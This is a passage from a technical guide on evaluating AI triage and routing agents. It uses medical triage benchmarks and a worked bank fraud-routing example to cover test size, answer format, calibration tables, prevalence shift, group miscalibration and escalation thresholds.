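Two scenarios give only a very rough estimate of ρ, but no value of ρ can make up for the missing scenarios. Treating the 64 responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 64%. That interval applies to further variants of the same two patients, and the result for a third kind of emergency could easily fall outside it.

Larger tests have the same problem in a milder form. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, gave 20 models the same 900 synthetic patients and scored how well they picked out those who needed more than routine care. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 out of 100. Its confidence interval was 69.5 to 77.3 when the company resampled patients within each medical condition, but 56.6 to 87.3 when it resampled whole conditions. Resampling whole conditions also reduced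 the number of model pairs the company could tell apart from 140 to 86, out of 190. The wider interval is the one to use for conditions that weren't in the test.

The number of separate urgent scenarios in a report matters more than the number of responses, which can be far larger. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* describes a test in which nine models produced 1.7 million recommendations from 1,000 emergency department cases, each rewritten for 32 patient profiles. Its 1,000 cases make it a good-sized test, though a much smaller one than the 1.7 million recommendations suggest.

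### A letter, free text or a conversation

The exam-style prompts for ChatGPT Health told it to use only the information in the message and to pick exactly one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to find out how much of the undertriage came from this format, and got opposite results.

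For the first, they used language models to help write 17 new scenarios, including asthma and ketoacidosis, and tested five models available in early 2026. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts, and 70.1% of the time with messages written as a patient might write them and no restriction on the answer. The largest difference came from the asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department 4 times when it had to answer with a letter and 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

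The second study used the 60 original vignettes and six models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This time free answers to patient-style messages did worst:

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
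| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the reversal. The first study used different cases, and its ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill. It also changed several parts of the prompt at once. Most importantly, free answers must be converted into letters before they can be scored. Two language models did this in the second study, and the conversion lowered the scores. Every free answer they counted as undertriage of an emergency was a C, "within 24 to 48 hours". But in the symptoms-only cases, these answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The models chose C because the scale has no letter for "today".

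This is a good reply to anyone who quotes 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. For the asthma vignette without test results, the models answered C in 8 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and in 10 of 12 when they responded to a patient-style message by choosing a letter. Those answers are errors if D is the only defensible answer for that patient. The doctor who audited the second study didn't think it was, although the three doctors in the original study had agreed closely with one another. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 original misses, so the 52% figure depends heavily on a label that clinicians dispute.

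The 16.7% also isn't directly comparable with the 52%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, and on that variant ChatGPT Health had missed one of four emergencies. They tested models directly, without access to the ChatGPT Health product. They acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how judges score it. In the title of an earlier version, they blamed the format and "not model capability", but they have since softened that title.

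OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment, but it has also said the product can "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted the term "stress test" after a reviewer suggested it. The term is fair because a stress test can reveal a weakness without measuring how often people encounter it.

AcuityBench gives better evidence on format because it has far more cases. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models 527 cases with a clear answer, once asking for a label and once letting the model reply as it would in a chat. In conversation, every model overtriaged less and undertriaged more. Three of them show the pattern:

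| Model | Undertriage, label | Undertriage, conversation | Overtriage, label | Overtriage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.4's undertriage doubled, although its accuracy was 77.2% in both formats. In emergencies, the models often began with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and only later listed the signs that call for an emergency department visit. A language model judged these replies too, but it agreed with human raters at least as often as two human raters agreed with each other.

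The test format is easier to choose for a routing agent than for a public chatbot. If the agent writes a queue name into a case record, the test should require exactly that output. If the agent also replies to the customer, the evaluator should check the reply separately, because the agent could put a message in the urgent queue but tell the customer there is no hurry. The labels should match the real queues, so "today" and "tomorrow" should be separate labels if the organization treats them differently.

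None of these tests let a model ask a question and use the answer. In their second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. They recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask questions and gets the same facts when it does.

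### Other systems and newer models

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side*, gave the 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that retrieves medical evidence before it answers. It undertriaged 8 of the 64 emergency responses (12.5%), all from vignettes without test results. It also recommended a medical visit for 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home, about the same as ChatGPT Health's 65%.

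In 65 of the 960 responses, OpenEvidence declined to choose a level. Jia and colleagues count these refusals separately and report an accuracy of 71.3% for the 449 clear-case responses that did include a level. Over all 480, the accuracy is about 67%, against 66% for ChatGPT Health. So the two systems were right about equally often, yet one missed a quarter as many emergencies. A routing agent that declines to choose still leaves the case somewhere, and the evaluator should find out where and score it as that route. (In this test, refusals occurred only in less urgent cases.)

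The comparison between the two products is still based on two emergency scenarios, and the ChatGPT Health figures are for the January 2026 version. Newer models have done well on other tests. In the MedSafe-Dx results of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases and GPT-6 Astra missed 2.2%, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15.0%. The two leading models also escalated about 27% of the benign cases.

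These low averages hide clusters of misses. GPT-6 Astra missed about 14 of 640 serious cases (2.2%), but 11 of those were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. A hospital that saw only the overall rate wouldn't know that the model missed nearly half of the pancreatic cancer cases.

There are also reasons to expect worse results in practice. The benchmark sets aside patients whose correct route is unclear from the intake notes. In an audit, AI reviewers judged 27.0% of the tested models' answers unsafe for the patients the benchmark set aside, compared with 14.8% for those it kept. Some of the top-ranked models had also helped write the rules or the reference answers. Cortico Health Technologies discloses all of this and has asked doctors to check the labels.

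Other tests include hard cases on purpose. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 vignettes covering clear emergencies, borderline cases, and atypical cases with misleading cues.

### Change one detail and compare

Comparing variants of one scenario is a very good way to find out whether a detail affects the route, because everything else about the case stays the same. However, these variants are a poor way to count emergencies.

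In the ChatGPT Health study, the remark that played down the symptoms had the clearest effect. Among vignettes with two acceptable letters, the answer differed from the original one in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. But only 3 of all 480 responses fell below the acceptable range, and of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. Where one letter was correct and the patient needed a doctor within two days or sooner, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 15 of 112 responses with the remark and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

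Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. For Black patients, the odds of undertriage could have been from half to more than seven times those of white patients. A report that finds "no bias" should give this kind of interval so readers can see how large an effect the test could have missed.

A result from one scenario can mislead here too. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal results, which suggested that irrelevant laboratory values suppress the banner. At a reviewer's request, the researchers extended the test to seven scenarios. In one of the other scenarios, the banner appeared more often with test results than without, and it never appeared in 10 of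 the 14 vignettes. The banner was unreliable, but adding normal test results didn't consistently suppress it.

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real patients' records for a similar test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026 as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the team took records from two US hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of them later got worse. The team asked several models which patient to see first, then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse and asked again.

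Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice against them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this harm appeared in every model and in both hospitals' records. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing wording was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful than neutral wording of the same idea. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews models' decisions.

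The UT Southwestern design has a clear advantage over vignettes because the patient's later decline, rather than a panel's opinion, shows which choice was harmful. But the models compared two patients at a time, and a busy department has many patients waiting. The 221,556 comparisons also reuse the same patients with 18 kinds of added detail, so the number of separate patients is much smaller.

When a test changes one detail of a case, ordinary variation in the results can look like an effect of that detail. Cortico Health Technologies added a line with a harmless working diagnosis to see whether it would make models less likely to escalate a case. In two early rounds of 250 cases each, the line seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 safer. In the full run of 900, the model made slightly more errors with the line, and none of the seven models tested showed a significant effect after correction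 for the number of tests.

The other mistake is to change the correct answer along with the detail. In one ChatGPT Health scenario, a patient with kidney disease has leg cramps. According to the study's notes, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, the symptoms alone justify C, while the laboratory results also make D defensible. Yet the researchers accepted C or D for both versions, with and without the results. As with reworded messages, someone should check the correct route for each version. A doctor who checked the 60 patient-style rewrites for Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that eight had changed the urgency or the content, and the team replaced them.

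### Written cases or real records

Written vignettes let the evaluator include rare emergencies and control every detail, but they tend to be too tidy. The simulated patients in the ChatGPT Health prompts gave exact symptom durations and organized histories, and half of them supplied test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real messages would be harder, so real error rates are probably at least as high as the ones they measured. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real patients can also answer questions, so the measured rates could be either too low or too high.

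AcuityBench includes both real forum posts and vignettes, and neither kind was uniformly harder. The models averaged 61% on the forum posts, 60% on one set of vignettes and 72% on another. The forum posts separated the models best, with scores from 37% to 85%. Models had the highest average, 79%, on a separate collection of health conversations, but three quarters of its clear cases were emergencies, which most models recognize well. An average over a test set is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the mix of cases.

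Real records have natural wording and real outcomes, and there can be many of them. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, for example, evaluated several models on 39,375 patients. But the most dangerous kinds of case are very rare in real records. If 1% of bank messages involve fraud, and one kind makes up 2% of those frauds, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain only about two examples of it.

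Published cases may also be in a model's training data. Cortico Health Technologies found that at least 15% of the patients in one of its earlier samples had an exact match in public data. An organization can avoid this problem by using its own records, as long as nobody publishes them or gives them to the vendor.

### A test for the bank's agent

The bank should build its test from 260 independent urgent scenarios and 500 ordinary messages. Of the urgent scenarios, 200 should come from its records and 60 should be chosen because they are hard.

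The bank should draw the 200 past frauds at random from confirmed cases, taking only one message from each scam campaign. If it instead took five messages from each of 40 campaigns, and the correlation between results within a campaign (ρ) was 0.5, the 200 messages would provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67 independent ones. If the records contain only 120 separate campaigns, the bank has 120 scenarios and should report that number.

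The number of scenarios needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. With 200 scenarios, an agent that catches 160 has a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. One that catches 190 has an interval of about 91% to 97%. So 200 scenarios are enough to tell an agent like A from one like B, and to include most kinds of fraud. A kind that accounts for 2% of campaigns has a 30% chance of being absent from a random sample of 60, but only a 2% chance of being absent from 200.

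A smaller test can still show whether sensitivity exceeds a chosen minimum. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is above 95%, the bank needs to test the agent on at least 59 independent frauds if it misses none, 93 if it misses one, and 124 if it misses two.

For the 60 hard fraud cases, investigators name the 12 kinds of fraud they fear most, and evaluators write five different scenarios of each. "Someone is emptying my account" is a textbook case. In a fraud that is still developing, a customer might ask to raise her transfer limit because "the security team" has told her to move her savings. Other scenarios could include a victim who defends the scammer, or a message that mentions a strange payment only after a long complaint about a lost card. If the agent misses half of all messages of one kind, five scenarios have a 97% chance of showing at least one miss. Evaluators should report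 these results separately for each kind and leave them out of the sensitivity figure, because the cases are not a random sample.

The 500 ordinary messages are a random sample of messages that didn't report fraud, included so that the test also measures overtriage. An agent like A would mark about 26 of them urgent, and one like B about 71.

If the agent chats with customers, each scenario also needs a sheet of facts that the customer will reveal only if asked, with the replies written in advance. One fact might be that a caller told her to keep the transfer secret. The evaluator should record the final route and how many questions it took to get there, because money may be leaving the account while the agent asks them. The evaluator should also check where the case goes if the customer stops replying halfway. (Whether the agent hands doubtful cases to a person needs its own test.)

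For the one-detail tests, the bank reruns the 200 past frauds with one change at a time, such as a relative who thinks it's nothing, a note that the customer contacts the bank often, or a record of an earlier false alarm. It also runs the unchanged messages twice to measure random variation. If a detail moved 9.5% of the frauds out of the urgent queue, matching the largest effect of psychiatric history in the UT Southwestern study, about 19 frauds would move. A 1% effect would move about two, which the bank couldn't distinguish from random variation. Five changed versions and two unchanged runs produce 1,400 responses, but they still cover only 200 scenarios.

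Finally, the evaluator has to rescale the results to the normal mix of messages, because the test contains a much higher share of fraud than live traffic does. Suppose an agent catches 170 of the 200 past frauds and marks 40 of the 500 ordinary messages urgent. In 10,000 real messages containing 100 frauds, it would miss about 15 frauds and raise about 792 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 50, the total is 792 + 50 × 15 = 1,542 units, almost the same as Agent A's 1,520. The interval around the 15 missed frauds runs from roughly 11 to 21, so the evaluator couldn't tell from this test which agent has the lower total.

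## Check stated risks against what happened

At a cost ratio of 50, the bank should mark a message urgent when the risk of fraud is above about 2%. This rule works only if about 2 in 100 of the messages to which the agent assigns a 2% risk turn out to be fraud. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. Discrimination is how well the agent ranks urgent cases above the rest.

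The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen urgent case a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Dividing every stated risk by ten doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on order, but it does change the routing. A message with a real risk of 19% now has a stated risk of 1.9%, which is just below the threshold, so it goes to the low-priority stream. An agent that gives every message a risk of 1% has the opposite problem. It is perfectly calibrated, since 1% of messages are fraud, but its AUC is 0.5 and it can't sort the messages by risk.

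A bank that routes cases by a threshold needs both discrimination (ranking riskier cases higher) and calibration (stated risks that match how often the outcome happens), while a team that works down a ranked list until its time runs out can manage with discrimination alone.

### A table by risk band

To check calibration, the evaluator groups messages by stated risk, adds up the stated risks in each group to get the expected number of frauds, and compares it with the number found. For Agent A, with invented figures, the result might be:

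| Stated risk | Messages | Average stated | Frauds expected | Frauds found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 7,000 | 0.02% | 1.4 | 6 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% to 0.2% | 2,200 | 0.10% | 2.2 | 9 | 0.41% |
| 0.2% to 2% | 200 | 0.55% | 1.1 | 5 | 2.5% |
| **Low-priority stream** | 9,400 | 0.05% | 4.7 | 20 | 0.21% |
| 2% to 10% | 350 | 3.8% | 13.3 | 15 | 4.3% |
| 10% to 50% | 170 | 20% | 34 | 27 | 15.9% |
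| Above 50% | 80 | 60% | 48 | 38 | 47.5% |
| **Urgent stream** | 600 | 15.9% | 95.3 | 80 | 13.3% |

Agent A predicted 100 frauds and there were 100, so checking only the total would miss its errors. It predicted 4.7 frauds in the low-priority stream, where there were 20, and about 15 too many in the urgent stream, so the errors cancel out. If 4.7 were the correct expected number for the low-priority stream, 20 or more frauds would turn up there less than once in a million tries. Agent A still ranks cases well, with an AUC of about 0.93.

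Sorting tends to produce this pattern because messages whose risk the agent overestimates are more likely to end up in the urgent stream, and those it underestimates are more likely to end up in the other one. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an online advertising system that picks ads by predicted relevance. For the same model, the average gap between prediction and outcome was under 2 percentage points across all the ads it scored, but about 8 points among those that reached the final auction.

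The row just below the threshold matters most for routing. Agent A put those 200 messages at 0.55% on average, but 2.5% were fraud, which is above the bank's threshold. Moving them to the urgent queue would catch 5 more frauds at the price of 195 false alarms, and Agent A's total cost would fall from 1,520 units to 1,465. If the agent were perfectly calibrated, no adjustment of this kind could be expected to save anything, and Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, start from that property as a definition of perfect calibration. (Five frauds in 200 messages is thin evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%, so the bank should check more messages in that band before it changes anything.)

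Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average absolute gap between the stated and observed rates in each band, weighted by the number of cases in the band. For Agent A it is 0.0034, or about a third of a percentage point. That looks excellent because nearly all messages have tiny risks, and misstating a tiny risk by a factor of four produces only a small gap in percentage points.

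*Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) points out that the choice of bands also affects the result. If the bank used ten bands of equal width, a common choice, the first band (0 to 10%) would hold 9,750 of the 10,000 messages, including some on each side of the threshold. It is better to put one boundary at the threshold, use narrower bands near it, and report expected and actual frauds in the low-priority stream as counts.

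### Agents and nurses who give only a level

A nurse who assigns level 3 hasn't stated a probability, but the evaluator can still check that the rate of a serious outcome falls from each level to the next. Suppose a hospital counts patients who die or need intensive care within a day, and finds 40% at level 1, 6% at level 2, 1.2% at level 3, 0.2% at level 4 and 0.5% at level 5. The rise at level 5 may be chance if it comes from one patient in 200. If it comes from ten in 2,000, someone should read those ten records, because nurses may be mistaking a particular dangerous condition for a minor complaint.

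Falling rates of critical illness show only that the urgency levels are in the right order. Rates of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% fall at every step, yet one in twenty patients in the slowest queue would be critically ill. To check more than the order, the hospital first has to decide how much risk it accepts at each level. The same applies to a routing agent that returns only a queue name.

The outcome should suit the scale, too. For ESI levels 3 to 5, resource use is a fairer check than death.

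### What hospital studies have measured

Research on AI triage has mostly measured discrimination. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of digital triage. They could pool only four, all testing models that predict which adult emergency patients will need critical care or get worse. The pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). Results varied a lot between hospitals, so the expected range in a new setting is wider, from 0.803 to 0.922.

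In each of the four studies, the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did, by 0.065 to 0.120. The studies were published between 2018 and 2021 and tested older prediction models, so they provide little evidence about agents built on current language models.

Ashour and colleagues couldn't pool calibration because the studies reported it too inconsistently. Of the 14 prediction studies they checked for bias, they rated one as low risk, seven as unclear and six as high, mostly because of how the researchers had analyzed the data. So there is decent evidence that such models can rank patients by risk, but very little on whether about 2% of patients given a 2% risk go on to have the outcome. A very high AUC can also be a warning sign. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found AUCs from 0.642 to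 0.991 and suggests that the highest may come from a model that had memorized its training data or had access to information about the outcome.

Ashour and colleagues also modeled what AI-assisted triage might do to 10,000 emergency visits. In their scenarios, hospitals missed 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and raised 45 to 120 more false alarms. They calculated these numbers by applying published error rates to an assumed share of critically ill patients, typically 5 to 10% where a study didn't report one. Even the worst combination, 120 extra false alarms for 12 fewer misses, is ten false alarms per miss avoided, which a hospital would accept if it considered a miss more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. But the error rates were measured at particular thresholds in particular hospitals. In a hospital where the model understates risk, the same threshold would catch fewer critical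 illnesses.

### Decision models

Calibration is a selling point for decision models, a newer kind of system. A decision model takes a case and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev in September 2026 and says its training aims for calibrated decisions.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with four general language models on 135 decisions from 62 patient cases. Each system had to divide its probability among four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a nonurgent visit, or recommend urgent care. The paper also scored a baseline that ignored the patient and always gave each action a probability equal to how often it had been correct in an earlier set of cases.

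| System | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.226 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.133 | 0.630 |
| GPT Sol | 0.241 | 0.632 |
| GPT Luna | 0.203 | 0.667 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.317 | 0.793 |
| Same guess every time | 0.009 | 0.730 |

Lower is better in both columns. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be correct, so good ranking and good calibration both lower it. Jev has the best Brier score, but its stated confidence was off by about 23 percentage points on average. The baseline is useless for triage but has by far the lowest calibration error, so an evaluator who reported only calibration error would recommend it.

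These calibration errors also cover only the option each system rated most likely. The bank needs to check the stated probability of fraud, even when fraud is the less likely option.

Another popular measure is the share of decisions a system could make on its own with an error rate of at most 5%. *Zuse* (2026) calls this the automatable share. The evaluator sorts the decisions by the system's confidence, highest first, and finds the longest stretch from the top in which at most 5% are wrong.

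The results depend heavily on how finely a system grades its confidence. In *Beveridge* (2026), the makers of a family of decision models tested 10,238 answers per system, and five general language models had an automatable share of zero. Each of the five gave the same top confidence score to between 23% and 67% of its answers. Fewer than 95% of those answers were correct, and no cut-off could separate the correct ones because they all had the same score. Jev did much better on medical exam questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that a confidence cut-off of 0.90 kept 69% of Jev's answers, of which 1.7% were wrong.

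A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a large automatable share, because the share depends on how well the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three sizes of one model, and the largest was best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones despite a higher calibration error. A cut-off set on one set of decisions can also allow more errors on another. In *Zuse*, a cut-off set for 5% errors on one set let through 8.9% on another.

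For urgent cases, the 5% margin has the same flaw as accuracy, because the agent that marks nothing urgent would have an automatable share of 100%. The bank should instead limit how many frauds the agent can miss, for instance to 5 of every 100 frauds.

### When urgent cases become more common

A calibrated agent can lose its calibration without changing at all. Suppose a wave of scams raises the share of fraud from 1% to 4% of messages, and the fraudulent messages look the same as before. Each message's risk has gone up. Writing odds for p / (1 − p),

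new odds = old odds × (odds of fraud now / odds of fraud before).

The odds of fraud have gone from 1/99 to 1/24, so every message's odds are about 4.1 times what they were. A message the agent rates at 0.5% now has a real risk of about 2% and belongs in the urgent queue. If the bank keeps its cut-off at a stated 2%, messages the agent rates between 0.5% and 2% will wait during the weeks when the fraud team most needs to see them.

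Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) begin *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* with a similar bank, where an outage raises complaints from one message in ten to four in ten. They simulated such changes by resampling five public datasets, on subjects including customer requests, financial news and hate speech, and compared Jev with a classifier trained on each task. Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the classifier's on only one dataset, by 1.7 percentage points. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that these shifts mattered less than the miscalibration the decision models already had.

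That is reassuring for ordinary message sorting but less so for fraud, because their measure again uses the most likely option and averages over all messages. A change in a rare class can do a lot of harm without moving that average much.

One correction needs no labeled cases because it estimates the new mix of cases from the model's own outputs. It lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 points on the two datasets where calibration had been worst. Adjusting the model on labeled cases helped far more, so the bank's investigators have to label some recent messages whenever the mix seems to have changed.

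Test sets with extra urgent cases cause the same problem. *Multidimensional Suicide Risk Assessment with Machine Learning using Electronic Health Records* (2026) calibrates a model on a group in which 25% of patients had the outcome, and warns against treating the result as evidence of calibration in real use. If only 1% of patients had the outcome in real use, a stated risk of 50% from such a model would correspond to an actual risk of about 3%.

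The bank therefore has to reweight each risk band of its own test, as it did the error counts. Per 10,000 real messages, each of the 200 test frauds represents half a fraud, and each of the 500 ordinary test messages represents 19.8 ordinary messages. A risk band with 8 test frauds and 100 ordinary messages appears to have a 7.4% fraud rate, but after reweighting it has 4 frauds in 1,984 messages, or 0.2%.

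### Too few frauds at the low end

Calibration is hardest to check in the low-priority stream, where it matters most. If an evaluator checks n messages and finds no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). To confirm Agent A's stated average of 0.05%, the evaluator would therefore need to check about 6,000 low-priority messages and find no fraud. The real rate is four times the stated one, yet a random sample of 1,000 messages from that stream has about a one in ten chance of containing no fraud. These checks also work only if someone eventually learns what happened to the messages.

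The evaluator can use wider bands at the bottom of the scale, and can pool several months of messages if neither the agent nor the mix of messages has changed. The table should show the number of cases in every band, as You and colleagues do for their charts, so readers can see which rows are based on only a few cases.

### Groups whose risks are understated

An agent can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one group. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) gives an example with types of question instead of types of patient. The decision model Tev1 had a calibration error of only 0.026 across all questions. But when asked whether a tumor had invaded bone, it stated an average confidence of 84.5% and was right 50.3% of the time.

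Triage nurses' error rates differ between groups of patients. Jennifer Hoffmann and colleagues studied children who came to 15 US emergency departments with behavioral health symptoms, and compared each child's ESI level with the level of care the child then received. HealthDay (2026) reports that nurses overtriaged 57.1% of 74,564 visits and undertriaged 8.5%. According to ALiEM, an emergency medicine education site, the adjusted odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children, 28% higher for Black children and 31% higher for Spanish-speaking families. If the undertriage rate were 8%, a 46% increase in the odds would raise it to about 11%.

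Patients in these groups were more likely than others at the same level to need more urgent care than it implied, so the level understated their risk. Black children also had 17% higher odds of overtriage, so their levels seem to have been less informative in both directions, and moving them all up one step wouldn't fix the problem.

The care a child received is an imperfect measure of how urgent the case was. If hospitals give some children less care than they need, an urgency level that was too low will look correct, and the true gap will be larger than the measured one. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that unequal access to care also makes ordinary hospital records hard to interpret, which is a reason to give nurses standardized cases instead.

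The bank can check groups by splitting the low-priority rows of its table. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,400 messages come from customers writing in a second language:

| Low-priority messages | Number | Frauds expected | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 8,400 | 4.2 | 15 |

The agent understates risk for all customers, by about tenfold for second-language customers and less than fourfold for the rest. If the same holds near the threshold, a second-language customer's message needs a real risk of about 20% to reach the urgent queue, and anyone else's needs about 7%. The bank intended the threshold to be 2% for everyone. With only five frauds, though, the bank can't estimate the tenfold figure precisely, and anything from 3 to 23 times would fit the data.

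With enough labeled cases, stated risks are easy to correct. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a simple rescaling cut the calibration error of a small decision model on triage cases from 0.108 to 0.013. But rescaling a group's scores can't improve how they rank the cases within that group. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven language models in English and African languages. Rescaling each language separately lowered the calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. Yet both before and after rescaling, the models could answer only about 8% of the African-language questions while making no more errors than in English. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, they could have answered 51%.

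If the bank finds this pattern among its second-language customers, it should correct their stated risks anyway, because that moves their messages up relative to everyone else's. The correction will cause more false alarms for them than for other customers until the agent gets better at telling their reports of fraud from their ordinary complaints.

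## Test when the agent hands a case to a person

Once the bank has corrected its agent's stated risks, it can also let the agent escalate a case instead of sending it to the urgent queue or the low-priority stream. A person then reads the escalated case and chooses the route. Reviews take staff time, so the agent should escalate only where a person's judgment is worth that time. The evaluator has to find out whether the agent escalates the right cases, and then whether the people who receive them choose the right route.

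### The escalation band

As before, let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed fraud 50. Suppose a review costs 0.5 units, which is £2 of staff time on the bank's earlier figures. For a message with a fraud risk of p, the three options have these expected costs:

- Routing it as not urgent costs 50 × p.
- Routing it as urgent costs 1 − p.
- Escalating it costs 0.5, if the reviewer always chooses the right route.

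Routing the message as not urgent has the lowest expected loss when the risk, p, is below 1%, because 50 × p is then less than 0.5. Routing it as urgent has the lowest expected loss when p is above 50%, because 1 − p is then less than 0.5. Between 1% and 50%, the agent should escalate.

Without a reviewer, the agent would send messages below about 2% to the low-priority stream and those above it to the urgent queue. Between 1% and 2%, a reviewer can therefore catch a fraud that the agent would have missed. Between 2% and 50%, which is most of the band, the only change a reviewer can make is to move a message down to the low-priority stream. This saves the fraud team a needless check if the reviewer is right, but misses a fraud if the reviewer is wrong.

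Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the frauds they read. Escalating now costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 × p, or 0.5 + 5p, and the band shrinks to between 1.1% and 8.3%. Other miss rates give these bands:

| Frauds that reviewers miss | Not urgent below | Urgent above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 33% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 49% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

When reviewers miss some frauds, the bottom edge of the hand-off range hardly moves, because cases below it go to the low-priority stream, where the agent misses every fraud. The top edge moves more, because cases above it go to the urgent queue, which misses none. A message with a 20% risk of fraud has an expected loss of 0.8 units in the urgent queue, but 1.5 units with a reviewer who misses one fraud in ten.

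This calculation assumes that the stated risks are calibrated and that every review costs the same. It also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any fraud, never raise a false alarm and answer immediately. If reviewers also marked 5% of ordinary messages urgent, the band would change little, running from 1.2% to 7.6%. Delay can matter a lot. If waiting for a reviewer loses a tenth of what urgent handling would have saved, each escalated fraud costs about 5 units, the same as if reviewers missed one fraud in ten.

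The bank can price a review policy with Agent A's calibration table:

| Stated risk of the messages sent to review | Reviews | Total cost, reviewers always right | Total cost, reviewers miss 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| 2% to 50% | 520 | 1,302 | 1,512 |
| 0.2% to 50% | 720 | 1,152 | 1,387 |
| 0.2% to 10% | 550 | 1,210 | 1,310 |

If reviewers miss one fraud in ten, checking only the messages that Agent A already marks urgent saves almost nothing. The bank does better if it leaves every message above 10% in the urgent queue and reviews the 200 messages just below the threshold. But Agent A understates the risk of those 200, so it would escalate few of them if it applied the 1% line to its uncorrected figures. Under every policy in the table, no reviewer reads the messages with stated risks below 0.2%, which include 15 frauds.

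### How language models decide to escalate

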